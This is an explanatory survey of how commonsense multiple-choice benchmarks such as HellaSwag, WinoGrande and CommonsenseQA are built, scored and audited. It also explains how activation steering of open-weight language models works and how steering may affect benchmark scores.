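# Commonsense reasoning benchmarks and the effects of steering on open-weight language models

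## Commonsense questions, open-weight models and steering

Commonsense reasoning means drawing inferences from unstated everyday knowledge about objects, events and people. Researchers test it in language models with multiple-choice benchmarks such as CommonsenseQA. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a revolving door, which is convenient for people walking in both directions, also serves as a security measure. The options are a bank, a library, a department store, a mall and New York. The correct answer is a bank, according to the answer key reproduced on the *CommonsenseQA* page of the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit.

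The wording of the question does not determine the answer. A person who answers correctly knows that a revolving door lets people through more or less one at a time, that a bank keeps money on the premises and has reason to control who comes in, and that malls and department stores depend on crowds walking in freely. New York can be ruled out because it is a city, not a kind of building. Language models can write out similar reasoning. One output in *PaceReasoner* (2026) picks the bank because the door stops a stranger from slipping in behind someone else, and one in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) rules out New York because it is not an establishment. But *FusionFactory* (2025) reproduces outputs that choose the department store, an understandable mistake because department stores do have revolving doors and goods worth stealing. A model can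 also choose the right answer for a poor reason. Another output in *PaceReasoner* picks the bank after a remark about germs.

Most questions in the set need more than one piece of such knowledge. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) labelled 100 of them by the kinds of knowledge a person would use and counted an average of 1.75 kinds per question. Knowledge of where things are found was needed for 41 questions, cause and effect for 23, the purpose of things for 18 and social convention for 15.

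Steering changes a language model's output by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Researchers have tried to raise reasoning scores this way, but they more often use steering to change other behaviours, such as flattery or refusal. Reasoning scores may also change as a result.

### From text to a probability

The models in these experiments are transformers, neural networks that take a text and return a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the process by following a single token. The model first converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which at this stage carries general information about the word but none about its neighbours. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks, each with two parts. The first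 part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. For example, if "water", "mud" and "fish" come shortly before "bank", attention shifts the vector for "bank" from the financial institution towards the riverside. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron, then processes each token's vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as a plain sum:

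h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, and a(l) and f(l) are the outputs of attention and the perceptron. The running total is called the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a text, in the residual stream or elsewhere. Its weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same for every text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives the dimensions of four models that recur in steering research. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token.

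After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts each logit z into a probability by dividing exp(z) by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. When the prompt asks for a letter, the answer to the revolving-door question depends on how much probability the model assigns to A compared with B, C, D and E, though benchmarks differ in how they determine the model's answer.

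### Why steering needs open weights

Steering a model requires reading the activation vector h during the computation and writing back a changed value. A benchmark can be run without this access. EvalScope's toolkit, for example, needs only the name of a model and the address of a service that runs it; it sends the questions and collects the answer letters. A company that offers its model only through such a service keeps the activations on its own machines, so outsiders cannot read or change them. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, experimenters run the computation themselves and can intervene at any layer. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel et al., 2023) presents its steering method as applicable to any GPT-style system that gives access to internal activations, and tests it on the open LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna models.

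Developers of closed models can steer them, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Beckmann and Queloz recount how researchers there found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then described itself as the bridge. Outsiders could not have run that experiment, so the research that others can check uses open models, mostly small ones. Raj's four models have seven or eight billion parameters. The largest model in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which compares 23 steering methods, has nine billion.

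### The difference-of-means vector

Work on steering usually starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents many properties as directions in its activation space, so that moving the activation vector h along a direction makes the property more or less prominent. Steering can work even if the hypothesis does not hold everywhere. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies only on the weaker claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough to be useful. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) attributes much of the unevenness in steering results to behaviours that a single direction approximates badly.

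The most common way to find a direction and use it has four steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, each example is a prompt with two answers, one of which panders to the user while the other does not.
2. Run the model on both versions and record h at a chosen layer, usually at the token that carries the answer.
3. Average the two sets and subtract: v = mean(positive) − mean(negative). This is the steering vector.
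4. While the model processes a new text, replace h with h + αv at that layer, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the positive examples average (3, 1) and the negative ones (1, 2). Then v is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). If a new question produces h = (0.5, 0.5) and the experimenter sets α to 1.5, the later layers receive h + αv = (3.5, −1). This may change the output of every later layer, with no change to the weights.

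In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built vectors from a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while a model continued the words "I hate you because". The continuation turned into a declaration of love. A single pair takes little effort to prepare, but its two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the property of interest. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Raj uses this version, known as CAA, with between 204 and 900 examples per behaviour. The same method can be used to steer towards correctness if the positive examples give questions with right answers and the negative ones give them with wrong answers.

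Experimenters choose the layer, token positions and strength when they apply the formula, so papers that report "steering" may differ in each.

The best layer varies with the model and the behaviour. Turner and colleagues used a vector to steer GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings. The vector had some effect even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and became less effective at later layers. Raj tries every layer at α = −1 and α = +1, picks the one with the widest gap in behaviour between the two, and then tests a window of nine layers around it at strengths from −2 to 2. Yang and colleagues intervene at layer 20 in both of their models for every method that edits a single place. Searching as Raj does gives the best chance of steering each behaviour. Using a fixed layer makes methods easier to compare, but some of them may work better at a different layer.

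Steering methods differ in which token positions they modify. Turner and colleagues add their vector to a subset of the tokens, CAA adds its vector to all tokens after the original prompt, and Li and colleagues repeat their edit for each token the model generates. On a multiple-choice test, the position determines whether the intervention affects how the model processes the question or only the step at which it produces the answer.

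Strength is the hardest setting to compare, because α = 2 means different things in different papers. Turner and colleagues multiply a raw difference of activations and report typical values below 15. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction. Raj rescales all vectors at a layer to a common length m before multiplying, and also reports the size of the push relative to the average length r of the unsteered residual stream:

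η = |α| · m / r

If the vector is a tenth as long as the typical residual stream, α = 2 gives η = 0.2, meaning that steering adds a vector one fifth as long as the residual stream. η allows more direct comparison across models than most numbers in this literature would, because it accounts for the scale of the residual stream, which varies between layers and models.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

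Prompting and fine-tuning also change what a model outputs. Ostermann and colleagues distinguish the methods by what the experimenter modifies. Prompting changes the input, for example by adding a request for careful reasoning, while fine-tuning changes the weights and steering changes the activations. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, and its effect lasts until someone restores the old weights. A steering vector works only as long as the program keeps adding it, so the experimenter can strengthen, reverse or remove it between two questions. Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt, by contrast, has no explicit control for strength.

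Steering is closely related to fine-tuning. If part of a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, then changing W to W + ΔW changes the output by ΔW·x, so fine-tuning also shifts activations, by an amount that depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) develops this into a general correspondence that holds for small changes, and reports trained interventions that came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning with 0.04% of the parameters. Adding the same steering vector αv at every token is a simpler case, equivalent to adding a constant bias to the layer, which is why Turner and colleagues describe their vectors as "virtual bias terms". Unlike fine-tuning and trained interventions, the difference-of-means method computes v from averages and requires no training.

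### Variants

Several families of methods depart from the basic recipe, and a result for one need not hold for another.

- Residual-stream vectors are the method just described. Some versions replace the difference of means with the main axis of variation in the activations, which principal component analysis supplies.
- Edits to selected attention heads are narrower. The attention part of a layer consists of heads that work in parallel, 32 of them per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues train a simple classifier on the output of each head to separate true answers from false ones, rank the heads by the classifier's accuracy, and shift only the best.
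- SAE features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to describe each activation vector with a few active components out of a very large stock. Each component has a direction, and the experimenter picks one that seems to match the target concept and adds it.
- Learned interventions are the product of optimisation. ReFT, for instance, trains a small edit to the activations on examples of the desired output while the model's own weights stay fixed.
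- Interventions that adapt to the input vary the edit from case to case. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) mentions conditional steering, which depends on the context, and vectors that change with the meaning of the input. Yang and colleagues also test a gate that sets the strength token by token and an auxiliary network that generates a new vector from a description of the goal.

These families overlap, since an intervention that adapts to the input may also be learned. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) divides methods only by whether they need training. This distinction matters for reasoning scores because a method trained on benchmark questions can pick up regularities of the benchmark, as fine-tuning can, and a gain is then weaker evidence of what the unmodified model could already do.

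### Two questions for the evidence

Steering might raise commonsense accuracy, since there is some reason to think that a model's activations contain information missing from its answers. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of a classifier reading LLaMA 7B's activations and the accuracy of the model's generated answers. If something similar holds for the revolving door question, and the activations favour the bank while the output names the department store, steering might correct the answer. If the model has never learnt what banks use such doors for, steering along a general direction for correctness can do little. TruthfulQA is also a favourable case, because its writers chose questions on which a common misconception competes with the truth.

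Steering a model towards an unrelated behaviour could lower its commonsense accuracy. Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, and Beckmann and Queloz explain that activating one feature then partly activates others. A vector for refusal or sycophancy could therefore disturb commonsense knowledge. The size of this effect has to be measured, and an experiment that measures only refusal will miss it. Raj checks for such losses when choosing the steering strength. While steering behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, he monitors three capability tests and rejects any strength at which the estimated loss could exceed a set limit. One of the tests is HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can identify the plausible continuation of an everyday event.

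## How commonsense benchmarks are built and scored

Seven multiple-choice tests recur in steering experiments: HellaSwag, COPA, StoryCloze, CommonsenseQA, Social IQA, Physical IQA (PIQA) and WinoGrande. They cover somewhat different parts of everyday knowledge and differ in where their wrong answers come from. The source matters because a model can sometimes identify a wrong answer by its style alone, regardless of the situation it describes.

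### Causes and stories

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, dates from 2011 and has the simplest design. Each item gives a one-sentence premise, and the model picks the more plausible of two causes or two results. In one item, the premise is that a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) reproduces this item alongside an item about results, in which someone tips a bottle and the liquid either freezes or pours out. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) explains that the person creating an item writes the premise, an event causally linked to it and another event with no clear causal link. The test has 1,000 questions, half for development and half for testing, according to Gordon's web page for it, *Choice of Plausible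 Alternatives (COPA)*.

In StoryCloze, the premise is a short story. In one item, Tom and Sheryl have been together for two years and spend a day at a carnival, and at the Ferris wheel Tom gets down on one knee. The two possible endings are that he asks Sheryl to marry him or that he wipes mud off his boot. A man might kneel for either reason, so choosing the proposal depends on knowing how such days tend to go.

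Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write about 50,000 five-sentence stories for *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*. Workers then read the first four sentences of 13,500 of these stories and wrote a right and a wrong ending for each. Each ending had to share a character with the story and make sense when read alone, so that nobody could reject it without the context. Three more workers rated every completed story. The researchers kept a case only if the ratings were unanimous for both endings, which left 3,742 cases.

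These precautions did not remove every clue. Talmor and colleagues cite later work in which models did well on StoryCloze by reading only the endings. People apparently write differently when they have to invent something false, and researchers call the traces this leaves annotation artifacts. Much of the design of the later tests is meant to remove them.

### Questions written from knowledge graphs

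CommonsenseQA takes its right answers and most of its wrong ones from ConceptNet, a large graph that links everyday concepts by relations such as "is located at". A worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that bear the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only correct answer. For "bridge", the question was where to stand on a river to watch falling water without getting wet. The worker then added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one they made up, for a total of five options.

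Related wrong answers make the questions much harder. When Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random concepts from the graph, the accuracy of BERT-Large, a leading language model of 2018, rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. They count 12,247 questions in the full set, though *Beyond Language* (2020) gives 12,102. The questions require many kinds of knowledge, most often about locations and causes.

Social IQA tests reasoning about people's motives, feelings and likely next steps. In *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) took short events from ATOMIC, a graph of the causes and effects of 24,000 everyday events. Workers turned each event into a small scene, wrote a question about it and supplied correct answers. In one scene, Alex has spilled freshly prepared food all over the floor, and the question is what Alex will want to do next. The options are tasting the food, mopping up and running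 around in the mess.

Workers deliberately wrote some of the wrong answers. For the rest, the researchers showed workers the same scene with a different question, such as what Alex needed to do beforehand, and collected correct answers to that question. "Have slippery hands" is a sensible answer about what came before the spill but a bad one about what comes after. These answers read like correct ones because the workers were trying to be right. Sap and colleagues checked this with a word list that rates emotional tone, and found that these answers were much closer to the correct ones than the deliberately wrong answers were. The test has 37,588 questions with three options each.

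### Household physics

PIQA tests knowledge of the properties of objects and what people can do with them. Web text rarely states facts of this kind, such as that a toothpick is a poor tool for applying eyeshadow, because people already know them. Each item gives a goal and two solutions. In one item, the goal is to find something lost on the carpet, and the solutions are to cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with a hair net or with a solid seal. The hair net is correct because a solid seal would stop the air.

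When Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) began collecting questions for *PIQA*, workers who had to think of a tool kept choosing forks and hammers. To get more varied questions, they gave each worker a page from instructables.com, a site of do-it-yourself instructions, for ideas. The worker wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", meaning a similar solution that fails for a subtle reason. Other workers then checked the items, and the researchers dropped those with low agreement, many of which needed specialist knowledge such as woodworking terms. In roughly 60% of the remaining questions the two solutions differ by only one or two words, so the answer depends on what the model knows about a single object or action. PIQA has more than 16,000 training questions, about 2,000 for validation and about 3,000 for testing.

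### Adversarial filtering

WinoGrande and HellaSwag use adversarial filtering, an automatic defence against artifacts. Researchers let a model try to solve the questions using any patterns it can find. Where it succeeds, they delete the whole question for WinoGrande and replace wrong answers for HellaSwag.

WinoGrande is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about pronouns. In the best-known one, the trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large. "It" refers to the trophy, but would refer to the suitcase if "large" were changed to "small". The reader has to know how containers work, because grammar doesn't help. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write many such pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one pair, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "_ had less time to get ready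 for school". The other sentence in the pair changes "less" to "more". Some pairs are about people and social situations, and others are about objects and their properties.

The workers produced 77,000 questions, of which 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. Many still had a pattern that no single reader would notice. In one pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because he was weak (or strong). A model can solve it by matching the negative word to the person described negatively. Sakaguchi and colleagues used an algorithm called AfLite to find such cases:

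1. Fine-tune the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discard those questions, and use the model to convert each of the other 47,000 into a vector.
2. Pick 10,000 of the vectors at random and train a simple linear classifier on them to predict whether the answer is option 1 or option 2. Record its predictions for all the questions left out.
3. Do this 64 times with different random picks. Each question's score is the share of its recorded predictions that were right.
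4. Delete the 500 highest-scoring questions among those that score at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with what remains, and stop when a round finds fewer than 500 questions to delete or no more than 10,000 questions are left.

In the first round, a question is left out of the training sample about 50 times in 64. If the classifiers get it right 45 of those times, its score is 0.90 and it is a candidate for deletion. A linear classifier does not reason about walls and climbers, so its success suggests that the vector contains a cue to the answer.

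The procedure left 12,282 questions, including 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing. Sakaguchi and colleagues also released the rejected questions as extra training data, which brought the total to 43,972. To test the filter, they compared the vectors of questions whose answer is option 1 with those whose answer is option 2. The statistical distance between the two groups fell from 2.53 to 0.12, whereas deleting the same number of questions at random left it at 2.51.

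A drawback of filtering was that it often removed one twin and left the other. *WinoGrande* reports that about a third of the questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the sentences left after filtering are not true Winograd schemas.

Each HellaSwag item describes the start of an everyday event and offers four continuations, one of which is true. In one item, a bearded man talks to the camera and makes faces. In the true continuation, he "holds up a razor and begins shaving his face". The false ones have him eating food on a ladder, scrubbing the floor, or wiping down someone's face before another man plays a flute. The true continuations come from video captions in the ActivityNet collection or how-to articles on WikiHow, and a language model wrote the false ones.

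Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, had introduced adversarial filtering with a predecessor of this test. Within months BERT answered over 86% of SWAG correctly. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found out why by taking the context away. BERT trained on the endings alone still reached 74.8%, so it had largely learned to tell human prose from the output of the weak generator behind the false endings. For HellaSwag they used a better generator, OpenAI's first GPT, and BERT-Large itself as the adversary:

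1. Generate a large stock of false endings for every context and assign several to each.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train BERT-Large on the larger part to pick out the real ending.
3. In the smaller part, replace the false endings that BERT recognises easily with others from the stock.
4. Make a new random split, train BERT again from its original state, and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
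5. Show people the true ending among five generated ones, and replace any generated ending that they find realistic.

Step 5 is necessary because a filter that favours false endings that fool a model also favours ones that are plausible. People scored only 60% on the ActivityNet part before this step and 94% after several rounds. BERT could still spot half of the generated WikiHow endings when they were three sentences long, but only about 40% when they were two, so the researchers chose two. The finished set has 70,000 questions, 25,000 from ActivityNet and 45,000 from WikiHow.

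Bisk and colleagues applied AfLite to PIQA, and Sap and colleagues used a light form of adversarial filtering on the validation and test questions of Social IQA. In each case, the filter removed patterns that one model from 2018 or 2019 could exploit, so a stronger model may find others. When Zellers and colleagues built a trial version of HellaSwag with the small BERT as adversary, the large BERT, which has three times the parameters, scored 63%.

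### Fact-heavy tests in the same tables

Papers on language models often report BoolQ, StrategyQA and ARC in the same table as the seven tests above, and some average all of them into one "commonsense" figure. These three require different knowledge from the seven, although the format is similar, with short questions, a handful of options and answers that usually require a step the question leaves out. BoolQ is closer to reading comprehension, because it pairs yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Everyone can work out that they need to compare two dates, but the dates are historical facts.

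ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, takes its questions from school science. *SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020) describes it as a mixture of knowledge types and groups it with datasets that lean towards factual knowledge. Talmor and colleagues similarly say that science questions often require common sense but also need specialised knowledge. A steering method that raises the average score over these tests may therefore have improved the model's recall of facts or use of a passage without changing its everyday inference, so the separate scores are needed to tell which abilities improved.

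### Turning probabilities into an answer

In the papers that introduced these tests, researchers mostly fine-tuned a model on the training questions and added a small output layer that scored each option, which is why the training sets are so large. Steering experiments leave the weights unchanged, so they need another way to get an answer from the model. Four methods are common, and they can give different answers from the same model.

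Two of them use the probability that the model assigns to the text of each option. Mostafazadeh and colleagues already suggested comparing endings in this way in 2016. If option a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ and follows the question q, its summed log-likelihood is

S(a) = log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

An option's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would continue the question with exactly those words. The experimenter computes this score for every option and picks the highest. The score adds one term per token, and each term is negative or zero, so extra tokens usually lower the total and put long options at a disadvantage.

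Length-normalised log-likelihood corrects for the bias against longer endings by dividing the summed log-likelihood S(a) by the number of tokens n. If one ending has 3 tokens and a sum of −6.0, and another has 5 tokens and a sum of −7.0, the first has the higher sum, but the second has the higher normalised score (−1.4 against −2.0).

| | Tokens | Summed log-likelihood | Divided by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
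| Short ending | 3 | **−6.0** | −2.0 |
| Long ending | 5 | −7.0 | **−1.4** |

The short ending scores higher by the sum, because its probability as a whole is about 0.0025, against 0.0009 for the long one. The long ending scores higher by the average, since its typical token has a probability of about 0.25, compared with 0.14 for the short ending. If the long ending is correct, the model gets the question right by the average and wrong by the sum, even though its activations are identical.

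Option length affects scores under both rules. Words become easier to predict as the context grows, so averaging tends to favour long options. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, measured this on HellaSwag, where in half of the questions the shortest option is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B chose correctly in 72% of the questions where the right ending was the longest option and in 59% of the others. Part of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since the generated endings are often shorter than the real ones. The researchers found that summed scores and scores divided by the number of bytes also varied with length.

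WinoGrande largely avoids the problem. Its options fill a blank in the middle of a sentence. According to *Beyond Language*, the model compares the likelihoods of the two complete sentences, which differ only in a name or noun.

A different bias arises when the options are labels such as "yes" and "no", because a model may find one word likelier than the other whatever the question. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, use length-normalised scores for the four commonsense tests they study, but on several other tasks with recurring labels they subtract the log probability that the label y has when "N/A" stands in for the question x:

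Score(y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y | N/A)

In the third method, the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of A, B, C and so on as the next token. Each answer is a single token, so the length of the options no longer affects the comparison. The model can also compare the options with each other, whereas in the first two methods it sees one at a time. But it has to connect each letter with the right text, which small models do less reliably, and it may give a letter a higher probability because of its position in the list.

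In free generation, the model writes a reply, which may begin with some reasoning, and a program extracts the answer, usually by searching for a letter or a fixed phrase. This method is the closest to how people use a chatbot, but also the easiest to disrupt. If the reply trails off or names two options, the program may find no answer and mark the question wrong, even if the model would have given the correct option the highest probability.

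Chizhov and colleagues ran HellaSwag with both scoring methods on two 32-billion-parameter models. Qwen 2.5 answered about 84% of questions correctly by average log-likelihood and 92% when it saw all four options and generated the number of one. OLMo 2 scored about 87% and 86%. The researchers did not try generation on models with one or two billion parameters, which are less likely to answer in the required format. Qwen 2.5's eight-point difference without steering is larger than many gains that steering papers claim, so comparing steered and unsteered accuracy makes sense only if both are scored the same way.

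### Chance, human accuracy and the room that remains

| Test | Knowledge it is meant to require | Questions | Options | Chance | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Causes and results of events | 1,000 | 2 | 50% | 98–100% |
| StoryCloze | How everyday stories unfold | 3,742 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| WinoGrande | People and objects, to settle a reference | 43,972 | 2 | 50% | 94.0% |
| PIQA | Objects and their uses | about 21,000 | 2 | 50% | 94.9% |
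| Social IQA | Motives, reactions and social consequences | 37,588 | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% |
| HellaSwag | What happens next in an activity | 70,000 | 4 | 25% | 95.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | Places, causes, purposes, conventions | 12,247 | 5 | 20% | 88.9% |

The human figures were obtained in different ways. The StoryCloze figure is 100% by construction, because its makers kept only the cases on which people agreed. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* gives 100% as the accepted value for COPA, while *Doing Good or Doing Right?* (2021) measured 98.0% on the test questions. The figures for HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and PIQA are the accuracy of a majority vote, which is normally higher than that of one person. The PIQA voters had first passed a qualifying test, and the CommonsenseQA figure is based on 100 questions.

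A model can score higher than people without knowing more about the world than they do. Bisk and colleagues expected this for PIQA because some apparent human errors turned out to be correct answers that took a web search to confirm. On Social IQA, the workers disagreed with the answer key on about one question in six. Gains above the workers' score are hard to interpret, since they may come from learning to match the key on questions where people disagree with it.

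Most experiments use far fewer questions than the table lists. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that the answers to WinoGrande's test set are not public, so researchers report results on the 1,267 validation questions. A gain of one percentage point is about 13 questions on that set, 5 on COPA's 500-question test set, and about 100 on HellaSwag's 10,042-question validation set.

How much a model's score can still improve depends on the test and the model's size. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* reports that some language models get nearly every COPA item right, so COPA can show that steering does harm but can hardly show that it helps. Larger models are approaching the same limit on HellaSwag. BERT-Large scored 47.3% when the test came out, while Qwen 2.5 32B scores 92%, less than four points below the human figure, and some of the remaining questions have faulty answers.

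Models have more room to improve on WinoGrande. *WinoWhat* lists published scores of 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 80.2% for Llama 2 70B, both at least ten points below human performance. A system called UNICORN had scored 91.2% on the public leaderboard by 2022, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* does not consider this a sign of much progress in commonsense reasoning.

These open-weight models date from 2023 to 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. They are still a fair guide to steering research, which largely uses models from that generation, usually smaller ones. Llama 2 7B scored 69.2% on WinoGrande. On HellaSwag, scored by average log-likelihood, Llama 3.2 1B reached 62% and Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 66%. A model of this size gets a third or more of the HellaSwag questions wrong, which leaves many errors that a steering vector could correct if the model has the necessary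 knowledge.

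## What audits and prediction studies show about commonsense scores

A small model's wrong answers on HellaSwag are useful targets for steering only if the questions are sound, and many have faults. In one, under the heading "Roof shingle removal", a man is sitting on a roof and the model must choose what he does next. The correct answer, according to the key, is that he starts pulling up roofing. One of the endings marked wrong has him ripping tiles off, which is nearly the same thing. In the other two, he wraps a pair of skis or holds a Rubik's cube. A model that chooses the tiles is marked wrong even though its answer fits the scene.

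Faults like this one reduce a test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Researchers look for these faults by auditing the questions. Construct validity is hard to establish without a clear definition of the ability, and benchmarks often lack one. The Decoder reported on a review in which 78% of benchmarks defined what they measure, but almost half of those definitions were vague or disputed. Criterion validity is how well scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability, and checking it requires testing many models on many tasks.

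### Faults in HellaSwag

The most detailed audit, *What the HellaSwag?* (Chizhov, Nee and colleagues, 2025), used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 of HellaSwag's validation questions. In one round, the model looked for bad grammar and nonsense. In another, it judged whether the official answer was the best one and whether any other ending was equally good.

| Fault | All questions | From ActivityNet | From WikiHow |
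|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical correct ending | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending(s) | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Nonsensical context | 4.9% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
| Nonsensical wrong ending(s) | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Another ending equally good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No sensible ending at all | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Official answer not the best | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

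Only 4.9% of the questions passed the first round without a fault, but some faults matter more than others. A typo in the context is the same for all four endings. Wrong endings are meant to be implausible, so the 84.5% partly reflects the design, although an ending that makes no sense in any context is easy to reject. Questions with several good endings affect scores most directly, and every model in the study scored higher when the researchers accepted those endings as correct.

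The rates are estimates by a language model, Claude. Claude was also given the official answers, which may have made it more likely to agree with them, so the 3.7% could be too low. Chizhov and colleagues cite an earlier sample of 300 questions in which 36% had errors.

### Choosing an ending without the context

Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the context, except for any opening words of the final sentence, such as "He" in the roofing question, and had ten models choose again. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same. When the researchers replaced the context with the dummy Latin text "Lorem ipsum", the eight smaller models kept between 55% and 71% of their choices.

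Llama 3.2 1B chose the right ending for 62% of the questions with the context and 47% without it, where guessing would give 25%. The much larger Qwen 2.5 32B, scored by average log-likelihood, fell from 84% to 62% without the context. Memorised answers are unlikely to be the main reason that choices stayed the same when the context was removed, because many of those choices were wrong. Llama chose the same wrong ending both times on 26% of all questions.

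Chizhov and colleagues conclude that HellaSwag does not accurately measure commonsense reasoning and that nobody should use it in its current state. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that a model can earn much of its score by judging each ending without the context. Including the context still raises scores by 15 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen. Rejecting an ending without the context can also require everyday knowledge, since some endings describe things that people hardly ever do.

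To make a better test, the researchers filtered the questions and called the remainder GoldenSwag:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | 6 | 10,036 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical context | 4,064 | 5,972 |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical correct ending | 191 | 5,781 |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 1,975 | 3,806 |
| Official answer wrong, no sensible ending, or several good ones | 695 | 3,111 |
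| Endings too different in length | 510 | 2,601 |
| At least seven of the ten models right without the context | 1,076 | 1,525 |

The length filter removed a question if its longest and shortest endings differed by more than 30%, or by more than 15% when the longest was correct. GoldenSwag is cleaner but narrower, because 98.2% of its questions come from WikiHow and nearly all the video scenes are gone. Smaller models scored lower on it than on HellaSwag, and larger ones scored higher. Without the context, the smaller models scored below chance. The last filter had deleted the questions that these same models got right without the context, so that result is not independent evidence of quality.

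### Rewording WinoGrande and cleaning Social IQA

*WinoWhat* tests whether models can still solve WinoGrande's validation sentences when they are paraphrased to put the blank at the end. The sentence about Robert, who woke at nine, and Samuel, who woke at six, might become "The one who had less time to get ready for school was _". Five language models drafted the paraphrases. The researchers picked the best draft for each sentence, edited 433 by hand and removed 82 sentences that were ungrammatical or otherwise broke the format's rules.

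All ten models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 2 7B fell from 69% to 58%, losing more than half of its lead over guessing. Scores fell on questions about physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal knowledge, although a few OPT models improved on the spatial or temporal ones.

Part of the drop may come from a change in scoring rather than from the rewording. In the original, the program inserts each name in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the words after it ("had less time to get ready for school"), which are the same for both names. In the paraphrase, nothing follows the blank, so the program scores the name itself, which may favor the more common name. The researchers think the new measure captures the task better and suggest that this could explain the drop. If so, the 11 points that Llama 2 7B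 lost reflect both the new wording and the new scoring rule.

Memorisation explains little of the gap. Llama 1's training data contained 22 of the validation sentences, but the models did not do significantly better on those. The training data for Pythia, another model family, contained none of them, yet Pythia 12B still fell from 63% to 52%.

In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2026) audited Social IQA and two other tests of social reasoning. They used five language models to locate suspect items and had people annotate them. They found duplicated questions, ambiguous wording and implausible answers, as well as scoring that rewards the form of an output over the reasoning behind it. Small changes in phrasing or available context also shifted scores considerably. They take this as a sign that a high score may depend on cues in the format. The filtered version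 of Social IQA used in later work has about 1,300 validation questions, down from about 2,000.

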